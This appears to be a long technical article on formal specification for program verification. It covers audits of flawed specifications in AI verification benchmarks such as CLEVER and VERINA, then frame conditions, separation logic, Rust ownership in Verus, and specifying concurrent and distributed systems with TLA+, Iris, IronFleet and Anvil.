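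Silva and colleagues combined both tests on 3,910 verified methods from VeriEquivBench and DafnySynthesis. DafnyCert settled 91% of them by itself, the team settled four more by hand, and a Claude Code agent settled the remaining 336 for about 27 cents each. Every verdict comes with a certificate that anyone can recheck in Dafny, so a mistake by the agent could not produce a false verdict. They found that 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong.

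These verdicts differed from the benchmarks' own labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. That figure is hard to interpret because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, which may contain several methods. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak (70%), and 88 of the 1,175 labelled weak were strong (7.5%). The labels mostly reflect how a language model produced each specification. The model first wrote a "strong" version that did not have to pass verification, then a "weak" version that did. In five of ten mislabelled cases the team examined, the version labelled strong had no postcondition.

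Human labels were better. In DafnySynthesis, 20 of 218 disagreed with the certificates. In 19 of those cases, the reviewers had labelled a weak specification strong. The other specification allows exactly one behaviour, but not the one in the task description, so the reviewers were right to reject it.

The certificates don't depend on what anyone intended. Some of the "strong" labels they contradict may belong to tasks with several acceptable answers, like the shared-elements method, so at most 70% of the "strong" labels are real mistakes. A specification can also be certified strong and still require the wrong answer.

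Weak specifications also occur in larger and more carefully written software. Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec, a 2024 tool, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. Other researchers have found similar gaps in verified distributed systems.

### Audits of CLEVER and VERINA

In CLEVER, a model reads an English description and writes its own Lean specification. It then has to prove this specification equivalent to a human-written reference, write a program, and prove the program correct against the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, turned this process into an audit by giving all 161 problems to three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent could report either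 that one was wrong, giving an argument or counterexample, or that both were fair readings of the description.

The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The verdicts came from the Claude runs, but the other two agents largely agreed: one or both found the reference at fault on 77 of the 81 problems where Claude had found a fault in the reference or in a helper function it used. An earlier team that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 problems.

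More than half of the faulty references (48) contain slips in writing Lean, many of which would be easy to miss in review. The most common is "and" in place of "implies", which affects 15 problems. For example, if a function calculates a remainder after division by p, which makes sense only when p is positive, the specification should be `p > 0 → Q`. If it is `p > 0 ∧ Q` instead, it is false whenever p is 0, whatever the program returns, so it is infeasible. One CLEVER problem has this mistake. Missing parentheses affect another 12 problems, where Lean groups the conditions wrongly. In one of these, a program that always returns −1 satisfies the specification. The most common error of meaning, in 21 problems, was misunderstanding the task.

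Another 13 references were sound but were based on one reasonable reading of an ambiguous description, while the agents used another. In one case, the reference did not constrain the order of the output, while the agents' versions preserved the order of the input.

Four tasks were impossible for reasons outside the specification that the model writes. One had a faulty helper function, and the polynomial task never required a rational root to exist. The other two depended on open problems, the Collatz conjecture and whether there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes. A program that meets either specification may well exist, but proving that it does would require solving the open problem.

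The audit can miss an error in a reference if an agent makes the same error. In three cases, an agent's own specification contained the same bug as the reference, so the two were equivalent. Agents can also raise false alarms. GPT-5.4 flagged as faulty eight references that passed the audit, five of which were in the group with ambiguous descriptions.

Harmonic's Aristotle proved that 23 of the programs in VERINA, about 12% of the set, do not meet their specifications. One of these programs returns the most frequent numbers in a list, and it fails when asked for two numbers from the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the postcondition accepts tied numbers only in order of first appearance, which the program does not follow.

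A counterexample like this shows that the program and the specification disagree, but someone has to decide which is wrong. The method also can't detect a weak specification, because the original program satisfies it. The error rate may depend on the benchmark version. In preliminary experiments, Sosso and colleagues counted only six faulty VERINA entries.

### Testing a specification with inputs and outputs

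Another way to test a specification is to check directly whether it allows a given input and possible output. In 2024, Lahiri proposed using a verifier for this. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to preconditions and applied it to specifications of Java methods. The tool replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output. The verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count.

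Each specification receives four scores. A correct postcondition accepts the right outputs, and a complete one rejects altered outputs, such as the right number plus one. A correct precondition accepts inputs the method handles, and a complete one rejects inputs on which it fails.

The separate scores help because one specification can be both too strict and too loose. Misu and colleagues give the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that excluded "+", although the method handles it correctly. The postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so it allowed the method to turn "a" into "Q".

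One study tested 14,936 specifications generated by two older automatic tools and six language models, all of which a verifier had already accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% of cases the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

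Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate (94% on one benchmark), but almost none of its specifications were any good. It collects candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier can disprove. A precondition is an assumption, so the verifier never disproves it, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. Among Houdini's specifications that had a postcondition, 91% rejected every valid input in the tests, so they were vacuous as far as those tests could show.

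These probes miss errors in cases the examples don't cover. Misu and colleagues used five correct outputs per task, with up to five alterations of each. An altered output may still be correct. For example, if both elements of an array equal the number being searched for, positions 0 and 1 are equally good answers, but a specification that allows both would lose marks. The combined score agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications, so it is more useful for comparing large groups of specifications than for judging a single one.

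The scores can also guide a model as it writes specifications. On one benchmark, giving Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol) the scores raised the share of its specifications that met the same standard on unseen tests from 60% to 75%. All three agents in the experiment improved, but two produced fewer specifications that verified, since a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

### Programs verified against almost nothing

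A verifier can accept nearly every program even when hardly anything has been specified. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier team's method with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote Dafny programs for conversion into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. The specifications of the rest allowed any return value. The example in the prompt also had no postcondition, and instead listed expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

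The programs were mostly fine, with 93% of all attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests. The proofs covered properties such as termination but gave almost no evidence that the programs' answers were right.

The headline figure in *Verified but Vacuous* is lower still, at 1.9%. It is the share of programs with a postcondition that mentions a function or predicate (a named condition) from a separate specification file. The check takes under a hundredth of a second, but it is a poor measure of quality, because `Max` would fail for having its postconditions written out in full, while a postcondition that refers to an always-true predicate would pass.

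Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, in which every verified component passes that check. Even so, 11% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 15% failed on another, the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Weak or mistaken specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also be responsible. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that verified and passed the tests, only 41% also had specifications (preconditions and postconditions) that passed VeriContest's checks.

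### What the errors do to scores

How an error in a specification affects a model's score depends largely on the model's task. If the model is given the specification and must write a program that satisfies it, an infeasible specification lowers the score because no program can pass. A weak specification tends to raise the score because there is less to prove. A specification that requires the wrong answer can leave the score unchanged, because a capable model can read it, write a program that gives that answer, and prove that the program complies.

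The CLEVER audit allows a rough estimate of these effects. Claude proved programs correct against the reference specifications for 104 of the 161 problems (65%). It succeeded on 70 of the 78 problems (90%) that had a sound reference and a feasible task, so the raw score understates how good Claude is at the task. However, the other 34 successes, a third of the total, were against faulty references and do not show that the program does what the description asked.

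If the model has to match a reference specification, almost any error in the reference lowers the score, because a correct specification will not be equivalent to an incorrect one. Claude wrote specifications that the audit judged valid for 159 problems, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Under CLEVER's own rules, it completed the whole process on at most 59 problems. Miranda and colleagues cite a near-perfect result, 151 of the 157 problems without a defect in their fixed parts, but this counts successes where Claude used its own specification and the audit judged it valid.

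Matching can also produce false passes. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent, even if they describe different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring each one to have at least one program that satisfies it.

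No system can prove more than 166 of VERINA's 189 programs correct, or 88%, because the other 23 have been disproved. If disproofs earn no credit, a model that scored 85% would be close to perfect, but a reader of the leaderboard would probably conclude that it failed on one problem in seven.

CLEVER's specifications are being corrected for its next release, and Vero, a newer benchmark, lets models report faulty specifications. Scores from before and after such corrections are not directly comparable.

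## Specifying programs that modify data in memory

Unlike most of the benchmark programs, much software changes stored data, and its specification must also cover what the code leaves unchanged.

Even `Max` needs a frame condition, a statement of what a piece of code leaves unchanged. Suppose a version of `Max` sets every element of the array to 0 and returns 0. Both postconditions hold when it finishes, because no element exceeds 0 and some element equals 0. Dafny rejects this version only because, by default, a method may not change existing objects unless its specification lists them. This default rule acts as the frame condition.

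### A transfer between two accounts

The method below moves money between two bank accounts. It has no frame condition yet, so Dafny would refuse to let it change anything.

```
class Account {
  var balance: int
  var next: Account?
}

method Transfer(from: Account, to: Account, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= amount <= from.balance
  ensures from.balance == old(from.balance) - amount
  ensures to.balance == old(to.balance) + amount
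{
  from.balance := from.balance - amount;
  to.balance := to.balance + amount;
}
```

`old(...)` gives the value an expression had when the method started. The `next` field refers to the next account in the bank's list, if there is one.

A variable of type `Account` holds a reference, which is roughly the object's address. Two variables can hold the same reference, which is called aliasing. If a customer transfers 30 from an account to itself, `from` and `to` refer to the same object, and the postconditions require its balance to end up both 30 lower and 30 higher. No program can do that, so the specification is infeasible.

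Aliasing can also cause bugs in code that looks harmless. Suppose a programmer implements a transfer by copying both balances into local variables, then writing back the two results. This works for two different accounts. But if the code transfers 30 from an account with a balance of 100 to itself, both copies are 100, so it writes 70 and then 130, and the customer gains 30.

The other problem is that the postconditions don't restrict changes to accounts they don't mention. Suppose the method also sets `from.next.balance` to 0 whenever `from.next` is a third account. Both postconditions still hold, even though the owner of that third account has lost their money.

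Adding a postcondition for every other account would not work. The documentation for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, points out that a caller may have variables the method cannot see. Similarly, *Dynamic Frames* (Kassios, 2006) notes that whoever specifies a module does not yet know all the variables of the programs that will use it.

### Dafny's modifies and reads clauses

In Dafny, two more lines fix both problems:

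```
  requires from != to
  modifies from, to
```

The new precondition excludes transfers from an account to itself. The `modifies` clause lists the objects the method may change. According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, the method may also change any objects it creates. Dafny checks each assignment in the body against this list and rejects the line that wipes a third account. Callers can then rely on every other existing account staying the same.

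The clause covers whole objects, so the method could still set `from.next` to null and cut the remaining accounts out of the bank's list. To prevent this, the specification needs another postcondition, `from.next == old(from.next)`, and a matching one for `to`.

Functions that depend on stored data have a `reads` clause:

```
function Total(a: Account, b: Account): int
  reads a, b
{
  a.balance + b.balance
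}
```

Dafny can conclude from the `reads` and `modifies` clauses alone that `Transfer(x, y, 30)` leaves `Total(c, d)` unchanged, as long as `c` and `d` are both different from `x` and `y`.

Both clauses come from Kassios's theory of dynamic frames. A frame is a set of memory locations, and it frames a value if the value cannot change while those locations stay the same. The main use of frames is this inference, where y′ is the value of y after the code has run:

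```
if    f frames x,  g frames y,  f and g have no location in common,
      and the code changes nothing outside f
then  y′ = y
```

The frames are dynamic because they can change as the program runs. For example, a list's frame grows when the list gains an element. Frames that start out disjoint stay disjoint if they grow only by adding newly allocated memory.

Kassios wanted to deal with aliasing hidden inside modules. In one of his examples, a module stores a set of numbers in a private array, and a variable elsewhere depends on a pointer into the same array. Inserting a number into the set can change that variable, although neither public interface refers to the other. Earlier methods prevented this by restricting how programmers could use pointers. Kassios instead lets a specification require that the set and the variable depend on separate parts of memory, called their frames. Leino,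 who designed Dafny, credits Smans and colleagues with the first automatic verifier to use this idea.

### Separation logic

Separation logic builds the absence of aliasing into the word "and". Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, describes it as an extension of Hoare's logic that he developed with Peter O'Hearn and others. It adds two main kinds of assertion:

- The points-to assertion `x ↦ v` describes a piece of memory that consists of a single cell, at address x, with v stored in it.
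- The separating conjunction `P * Q` holds if the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q.

If `from` and `to` are now the addresses of the two balances, and n is between 0 and f, the specification of the transfer is:

```
{ from ↦ f  *  to ↦ t }
  Transfer(from, to, n)
{ from ↦ f − n  *  to ↦ t + n }
```

(The braces now go around the conditions instead of the program.) The specification doesn't need a separate line requiring the accounts to differ, because one cell can't be in both parts of the memory. This shortens the specification more as the number of accounts grows. To require that ten accounts all differ, ordinary logic needs 45 inequalities, while separation logic needs nine stars.

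The frame rule takes care of everything else in memory:

```
      {P} C {Q}
  -----------------
  {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If the triple above the line holds, so does the one below it, provided that C does not assign to any variable that appears in R. Choosing `other ↦ s` for R gives:

```
{ from ↦ f  *  to ↦ t  *  other ↦ s }
  Transfer(from, to, n)
{ from ↦ f − n  *  to ↦ t + n  *  other ↦ s }
```

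The third account keeps its balance, although the original specification never mentioned it.

Hoare logic had a similar rule with an ordinary "and" in place of the star, but Reynolds shows that this older rule fails for pointers. Suppose address y contains 3 and a command stores 4 at address x. The command doesn't assign to the variable y, so the older rule lets us conclude that address y still contains 3. That conclusion is false if x and y are the same address.

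The frame rule is safe partly because triples in separation logic are stricter than Hoare's. They also require that the program not access any existing cell outside those that P describes. If the faulty transfer runs on a memory that contains only the two balances, it crashes when it tries to read `from.next`, so the triple is false and the verifier never applies the frame rule to it. The precondition therefore also limits which existing cells the program may modify, as a `modifies` clause would.

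O'Hearn's 2019 review, also titled *Separation Logic*, calls this local reasoning, in which a specification should need to mention only the memory cells that the program uses (its footprint). The approach also extends to programs with several threads. Researchers have used it in Rocq to verify a commercial operating system microkernel and a file system that survives crashes.

### Ownership in Rust

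The Rust compiler prevents most aliasing before any proof begins. Each value has one owner, which can lend it out either through any number of read-only references or through a single reference that allows changes, written `&mut`. The two kinds can't exist at the same time. The part of the compiler that enforces this is the borrow checker. In Verus, the transfer looks like this:

```
struct Account { balance: u64 }

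fn transfer(from: &mut Account, to: &mut Account, amount: u64)
    requires
        amount <= old(from).balance,
        old(to).balance + amount <= u64::MAX,
    ensures
        from.balance == old(from).balance - amount,
        to.balance == old(to).balance + amount,
{
    from.balance = from.balance - amount;
    to.balance = to.balance + amount;
}
```

The call `transfer(&mut a, &mut a, 30)` doesn't compile because it would need two mutable references to the same account. The function also has no reference to a third account, so it can't wipe one. The only new line in the specification prevents the receiving balance from overflowing.

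Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) explain in *Verus* how this simplifies the proof. Because nothing else can reach an account while the function is changing it, Verus can treat the account as a plain value and doesn't need a model of memory. For a call on accounts `a` and `b`, the solver receives the values of both accounts before and after the call. A third account `c` has the same value throughout, so there is nothing to prove about it. Verus doesn't recheck the borrow checker's work, so the borrow checker is part of the trusted base.

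Ownership also restricts how programmers can arrange their data. The Rust version omits the `next` field because, if each account owned the next one, a mutable reference to `from` would also cover every account after it, and the borrow checker would reject a separate reference to any of them. A Rust programmer would probably keep the accounts in one array owned by the bank.

Other tools use ownership in a similar way. Aeneas translates ordinary Rust into Lean functions that don't modify memory. According to a talk by the Lean developers, Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as its engineers rewrite the library in Rust.

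### Abstract values and representation invariants

A linked list stores each element in a node, together with the address of the next node. People who use the list care about the sequence of elements and not about the nodes. Its specification therefore describes each operation by its effect on an abstract value, which in this case is a sequence. A representation invariant then states what the nodes must look like for the list to be valid. In Dafny, the specification of a method that adds an element to the front might be:

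```
method Push(x: int)
  requires Valid()
  modifies Repr
  ensures Valid() && fresh(Repr - old(Repr))
  ensures contents == [x] + old(contents)
```

The ghost field `contents` holds the abstract sequence. Another ghost field, `Repr`, is the set of objects that make up the list and serves as the list's frame. The `fresh` condition allows only new objects to be added to this frame, so a node that belongs to something else can't become part of the list.

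`Valid()` is the representation invariant. It would require that following the links from the first node visits each node once, stays within `Repr`, reaches the end, and yields the values in `contents` in order. Each operation can assume the invariant holds at the start and may break it while running, but must restore it before returning. Much of this is boilerplate, and course notes from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon describe a Dafny setting that generates part of it.

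For a search tree, the abstract value could be a set of keys. The invariant would require each node's left branch to contain only smaller keys and its right branch only larger ones. A lookup follows only one branch at each node, so the invariant is needed to prove that a key it doesn't find is absent.

Separation logic can put the abstract value and the invariant into one definition. Reynolds defines a list that starts at address i and represents a given sequence roughly as follows:

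```
list ε i        means   the memory is empty and i = nil
list (a·α) i    means   for some j,  i ↦ a, j  *  list α j
```

Here ε is the empty sequence, a·α is the element a followed by the sequence α, and `i ↦ a, j` describes two neighbouring cells that contain a and j. The star means that the first node shares no cells with the later ones, so the list can't loop back on itself.

Abstract values suit grading because the grader can specify how `Push` changes the sequence and let the model choose how to store the sequence. But if the model also writes `Valid()`, it could update the ghost field and store no data. The specification therefore needs an operation that must return an element, such as `Pop`. The compiled program can't read ghost fields, so to implement `Pop` correctly, the model must store the elements in memory that the program can read at run time.

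### Doubly linked lists and shared graphs

In a doubly linked list, each node also points back to the one before it. Separation logic handles this with a slightly longer definition, but in Rust the list breaks the rule that each value has one owner, since two neighbours point to the same node.

Lattuada and colleagues solve this with ghost permissions. Each permission records an address and the value stored there, much like `x ↦ v`, and code can use the pointer only if it holds the permission. The borrow checker tracks permissions as it does ordinary values. Freeing the memory uses up the permission, so code that reads that memory afterwards doesn't compile. Their verified list keeps a permission for every node, and its invariant requires each node's two pointers to lead to the right neighbours, but the specification presents the list to callers simply as a sequence.

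Some Rust types also allow changes through a shared reference, which Verus normally treats as read-only. A specification for these types can state a condition that every stored value must meet, without tracking the current value. For a cell that saves the result of a slow calculation, the condition is that the cell is empty or contains the correct result.

Graphs are harder because many paths can lead to the same node. Reynolds gives the example of a procedure that copies a tree-like structure by copying its left part and then its right. If the two parts share nodes, neither the star nor the frame rule applies. A specification that only requires the left part to keep its abstract value would let the procedure rearrange shared nodes while copying the left part, which could damage the right part. Reynolds therefore requires every property of the existing memory to still hold after the procedure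 runs.

Even defining whether one node can reach another takes some work in Dafny. The reference manual uses a data type for paths, a set of nodes that limits what the definition may read, and a marker to show that the paths contain only existing objects. *Enforcing Structural Invariants using Dynamic Frames* (Garbervetsky, Gorín and Neisen) describes the absence of cycles as very hard to express by the usual means. Still, O'Hearn lists several successful proofs about heavily shared structures, including a proof of the copying algorithm in a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory.

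### How well models handle such code

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether models could specify and verify whole data structures in Verus, using 11 Rust modules that included a search-tree map, a bitmap, a lock and a set of account-transfer routines. The modules had 5 to 21 functions each, counting tests. The model received finished code and unit tests and had to add the abstract values, invariants, preconditions, postconditions and proofs.

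One module was a ring buffer, a fixed-size array that the program treats as a circle, with `head` and `tail` marking where the contents begin and end. A good abstract value for it is the sequence of current elements together with the capacity. The model sometimes just copied the array, `head` and `tail`, which is valid but brings the circular arithmetic into every later specification. VeriStruct therefore prompts the model again for a more abstract value, which usually works.

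The unit tests stop the model from writing specifications that require almost nothing. Verus has to prove each assertion in the tests from the methods' specifications alone. If a test adds an element to the buffer and checks that the same element comes out, verification will fail if `dequeue` has no postcondition. VeriStruct then asks the model to strengthen the postcondition.

| System | Model | Modules verified (of 11) | Functions verified (of 129) |
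|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStruct | OpenAI o1 | 10 | 128 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 102 |
| One prompt, repeated with error messages | OpenAI o1 | 4 | 52 |

VeriStruct completed the account-transfer module in four model calls and just over a minute. It failed on only one function, in a module for the nodes of a binary search tree. For the bitmap, the model used a simpler abstract value than the human experts had, one long sequence of bits instead of a sequence of 64-bit blocks.

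These are good results for models that are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But a weak postcondition counts as verified if every test assertion follows from it, so the specifications are only as reliable as the tests. The modules are also small, and the model did not have to write any of the executable code. On AlgoVeri, models did have to write the code, and they scored lower in Verus than in Dafny. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to Verus's stricter treatment of memory.

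In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) used harder code, including a memory allocator and its linked list. They deleted parts of existing proofs and asked four coding agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, to restore them within 20 minutes. The agents filled 75–85% of the individual gaps, but completed only 29–47% of modules when they had to fill all the selected gaps together. All of this code also involves threads, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from memory alone.

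## Specifying concurrent and distributed software

In the examples so far, only the running method could change the program's data. Concurrent programs run several threads at once, and distributed systems run on several machines, so other code can change the data before the method finishes.

### A counter shared by two threads

Threads A and B share a counter `c` that starts at 0. Each has its own variable `t` and runs this code once:

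```
t := c;
c := t + 1;
```

If only one thread runs the code, it satisfies the obvious postcondition, `c == old(c) + 1`. If two threads, A and B, run it, both may read 0 before either writes. Both then write 1, and one increment is lost.

Most processors can read, add and write in one atomic (indivisible) step called fetch-and-add, which returns the old value. With it, the counter always ends at 2, but the postcondition can still fail. A may add one and then pause before returning while B also adds one, so `c` is two larger when A returns than when A started. Since the code is now correct, the specification has to change.

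Weakening the postcondition to `c >= old(c) + 1` makes it true, but then a thread that adds five also passes. A better fix is to give threads A and B ghost variables, `a` and `b`, that record how much each has added to `c`. A's postcondition is that `a` is 1, and B cannot make this false because only A may change `a`. The invariant `c == a + b` always holds, so once both threads have finished, `a` and `b` are both 1 and `c` is 2.

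That specification applies only to two threads that each add one. For a counter that any program might use, the usual requirement is linearizability, which Herlihy and Wing introduced in 1990. Each call must appear to take effect at a single moment between its start and its return, and the results must match those of running the calls one at a time in the order of those moments.

| What happens | Result | Linearizable? |
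|---|---|---|
| Two increments overlap | One returns 0, the other 1 | Yes |
| Two increments overlap | Both return 0 | No, because the later one should return 1 |
| An increment finishes, then a read starts | The read returns 0 | No, because the increment has already taken effect |
| An increment and a read overlap | The read returns 0 or 1 | Yes, either way |

A linearizable counter therefore needs only the ordinary specification of a counter and this one extra requirement.

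### Safety, liveness and fairness

*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes safety properties, which rule out incorrect actions, from liveness properties, which require that something useful eventually happens. "When both threads have finished, `c` is 2" is a safety property. A program whose threads wait for each other forever satisfies it, so the specification also needs a liveness property, such as "both threads eventually finish". A finite run can show that a program violates a safety property, but not that it violates this liveness property, because the threads might still finish later.

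Liveness depends on the scheduler too. If the operating system never runs B, the counter stays at 1 regardless of the code. Specifications therefore include fairness assumptions. Weak fairness means that if a step stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens. This is enough to guarantee liveness for two threads that each use fetch-and-add once.

Weak fairness is not enough if threads A and B share a lock and increment forever. A may release the lock and take it again each time before B gets a turn. B's step keeps becoming possible but never stays possible, so weak fairness allows B to wait forever. Strong fairness rules this out because it requires a step that is possible infinitely often to happen eventually. But a simple lock does not guarantee strong fairness, so a proof that assumes it may not apply to the real program.

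### Refinement and TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing systems as state machines. Amazon and Microsoft, among others, use it to check designs. Without its header, a TLA+ specification of the counter is:

```
VARIABLES c, done
vars   == <<c, done>>
Init   == c = 0 /\ done = {}
Add(t) == /\ t \notin done
          /\ c' = c + 1
          /\ done' = done \union {t}
Next   == \E t \in {"A", "B"} : Add(t)
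Spec   == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)

Safety   == [](c = Cardinality(done))
Liveness == <>(c = 2)
```

The set `done` contains the threads that have added one, and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually". `Spec` requires every step that changes the variables to be an `Add`, and `WF` adds weak fairness. The model checker TLC visits all four reachable states and tests both properties.

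The original two-line program corresponds to a more detailed machine that reads and writes in separate steps. This machine would be a refinement of the simpler one above if each of its behaviours matched one that the simpler machine allows. The usual proof maps each state of the detailed machine to a state of the simpler one and shows that each detailed step corresponds to zero or more steps of the simpler machine.

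Reading `c` corresponds to no abstract step. If both threads read 0 and A then writes 1, A's write matches `Add("A")`. B's write then puts B in `done` but leaves `c` at 1, which no abstract step can do, so the refinement fails. If the abstract machine had no `done` variable, B's write would look like no change, and the refinement would hold despite the lost increment. An abstract machine therefore has to record everything its users care about. Linearizability can also be expressed as refinement, with an abstract machine that carries out each operation in one step.

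TLC, the TLA+ model checker, checks a model of the program rather than its code, and it covers only the cases it can list, such as runs with two threads. To grade a program with TLA+, someone also has to check that the program matches the model.

### Iris and Verus

Iris and Verus can prove properties of the code itself. Iris is a framework for separation logic in Rocq. In basic separation logic, only one thread can own the cell `c ↦ n`, but here both threads need it. Iris solves this by placing the cell in a shared invariant, roughly:

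```
∃ a b.   c ↦ a + b   *   A has added a   *   B has added b
```

A thread may take the cell out for one atomic step if it restores the invariant by the end of that step. With fetch-and-add, thread A raises both `c` and its own contribution by one, so the invariant still holds. The proof fails for the two-line version because A must return the cell between its read and its write. By the time A writes, `c` may no longer equal `t`, so `t + 1` may not be the right total.

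For linearizability, Iris has logically atomic triples:

```
⟨ c ↦ n ⟩   fetch_and_add(c)   ⟨ c ↦ n + 1,  result n ⟩
```

Here n is the counter's value when the operation takes effect, which may differ from its value when the call began. Iris's ordinary triples, like Hoare's, don't require a program to finish, so specifying liveness requires extensions.

Verus expresses the same idea as a tokenized state machine. Its examples include this counter, under the name `count_to_two`. The state has three fields, `counter`, `a_done` and `b_done` in the simplified version here, and A's transition is:

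```
transition!{ add_a() {
    require(!pre.a_done);
    update counter = pre.counter + 1;
    update a_done = true;
} }
```

Verus turns each field into a ghost token. Thread A holds the token for `a_done`, and the token for `counter` stays with the shared variable. When A runs fetch-and-add, ghost code attached to that instruction exchanges both tokens for updated ones, and Verus accepts the exchange only if a transition permits it. Rust's ownership rules stop thread B from using A's token. The programmer also proves that every transition preserves the machine's invariant, which is that `counter` equals the number of threads that have finished. Verus has no built-in temporal logic, so programmers need additional definitions to state liveness properties.

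### IronFleet

The machines in a distributed system share no memory and communicate only by messages. The IronFleet project verified two such systems in Dafny. IronRSL keeps identical copies of a service on several machines and uses the Paxos protocol to agree on the order of requests. IronKV, a key-value store, saves values under names and spreads them over several machines.

Each system has a short specification that describes a single central machine. Hawblitzel and colleagues illustrate the method with a lock that passes between hosts. The specification's only state is a list of the hosts that have held the lock, and its only step adds a host to the end. It also limits what an outside observer may see by requiring any message that announces the nth turn with the lock to come from the nth host in the list.

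The protocol layer describes how hosts pass the lock by sending messages. Its main invariant is that either one host holds the lock or one transfer message is in transit. The code each host runs is the layer below, and it handles bytes, fixed-size integers and packet formats. Dafny checks that the code refines the protocol and that the protocol refines the specification.

These proofs treat each host's step as atomic, although real hosts run at the same time. IronFleet justifies this by arguing that events can be reordered. If a host receives all its messages in a step before it sends any, the events of that step can be grouped together without changing what any host observes. Dafny checks that the code follows this rule (and a related one about reading the clock), but it does not check the argument that the rule is sufficient, which is made only on paper.

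The network in the model can delay, drop, reorder or duplicate any message. If it drops the message that transfers the lock, no host ever holds the lock again. This still satisfies the safety specification, because two hosts never hold the lock at once. Detecting this failure requires a liveness property, such as "every host eventually gets another turn".

Liveness is much harder to prove than safety, because a safety proof can show that each step from one state to the next preserves an invariant, while a liveness proof concerns infinite sequences of states. The liveness proof for IronRSL is a chain of events, each of which must eventually follow the one before. For example, a replica that has received a request eventually suspects that the current leader has failed, then tells a possible successor, and a successor that hears from enough replicas takes over.

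### Anvil

For some software, liveness is the main requirement. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on clusters of machines, relies on programs called controllers. A controller compares the cluster with a description of what its users want and tries to remove any differences. In *Anvil* (2024), Sun, Ma and colleagues verified three controllers in Verus.

For example, an unverified controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate, has a bug in how it recovers from crashes. The controller creates a network service, then a configuration, then the application. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts, detects that the service exists, and never creates the configuration. It does nothing forbidden, so a safety property could easily miss the bug.

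Anvil's specification is a single formula:

```
∀d.  □( □desire(d)  ⇒  ◇□match(d) )
```

`□` and `◇` are the usual symbols for "always" and "eventually". The formula requires that if the users' description of the cluster stops changing at d, the cluster eventually matches d and stays that way. It would rule out 69% of the bugs that two testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers. However, it sets no deadline, so a controller that took a year to match d would pass.

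For each controller, someone must also define `match`. For ZooKeeper, `match` requires, among other conditions, that the service, configuration and application exist and that the application has the right number of copies.

The proof also depends on a model of the network, the Kubernetes servers and other controllers. In this model, the controller can crash any number of times but must eventually stop crashing, because a controller that crashed at every step could never finish. The model also assumes that a built-in controller eventually stops changing the object the verified controller is trying to update, because otherwise the verified controller could lose every race to update it.

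| System | Failures the specification allows | What safety assumes | What liveness also assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronRSL | Lost, late, reordered and repeated messages; stopped machines | Nobody alters messages or forges addresses | Enough replicas keep running, and messages between them eventually arrive on time |
| IronKV | The same | The same | Every machine keeps running, and a message sent repeatedly eventually arrives |
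| Anvil controllers | Controller crashes, failed requests, reordered messages | The model of Kubernetes is accurate | Failures and interference eventually stop, and every component gets its turn |

A stopped machine cannot break IronKV's safety guarantee, since it simply takes no more steps, but its liveness guarantee no longer applies.

### Hard to state or hard to prove

These systems show that concurrent code can be specified, contrary to a common claim. Linearizability adds one requirement to an ordinary specification, and Anvil's main property fits on one line. The proofs for the three controllers are much longer, at 4.5 to 7.4 lines per line of code.

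The environment a program runs in can be difficult to specify. VeruSAGE-Bench (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of proof tasks from Rust systems. Its tasks from Anvil's controllers come with an average of 2,037 lines of specification, much of it describing the system around the controller. A mistake in that description can make the guarantee worthless, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

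VerusWeave fixes the code and specifications, so it measures only the difficulty of proof. In 42 of its 75 focused tasks, an agent restores ghost code around an atomic operation. In the other 33, it restores the proof that a transition preserves an invariant. Another 17 tasks remove all the selected proofs from a whole module. The tasks come from a memory allocator, a library that replicates data structures, a verification library for the Asterinas operating system, and Verus's own examples. Ribeiro and colleagues included the examples because public projects that use these features are scarce.

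The four agents completed 56 to 64 of the focused tasks (75–85%), but only 5 to 8 of the modules (29–47%). Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one at a time. But modules average about four gaps, and if agents filled each gap independently at their focused-task success rates, they would finish roughly 35–53% of the modules. Most of the drop may therefore come from having more chances to fail within the same 20-minute limit.

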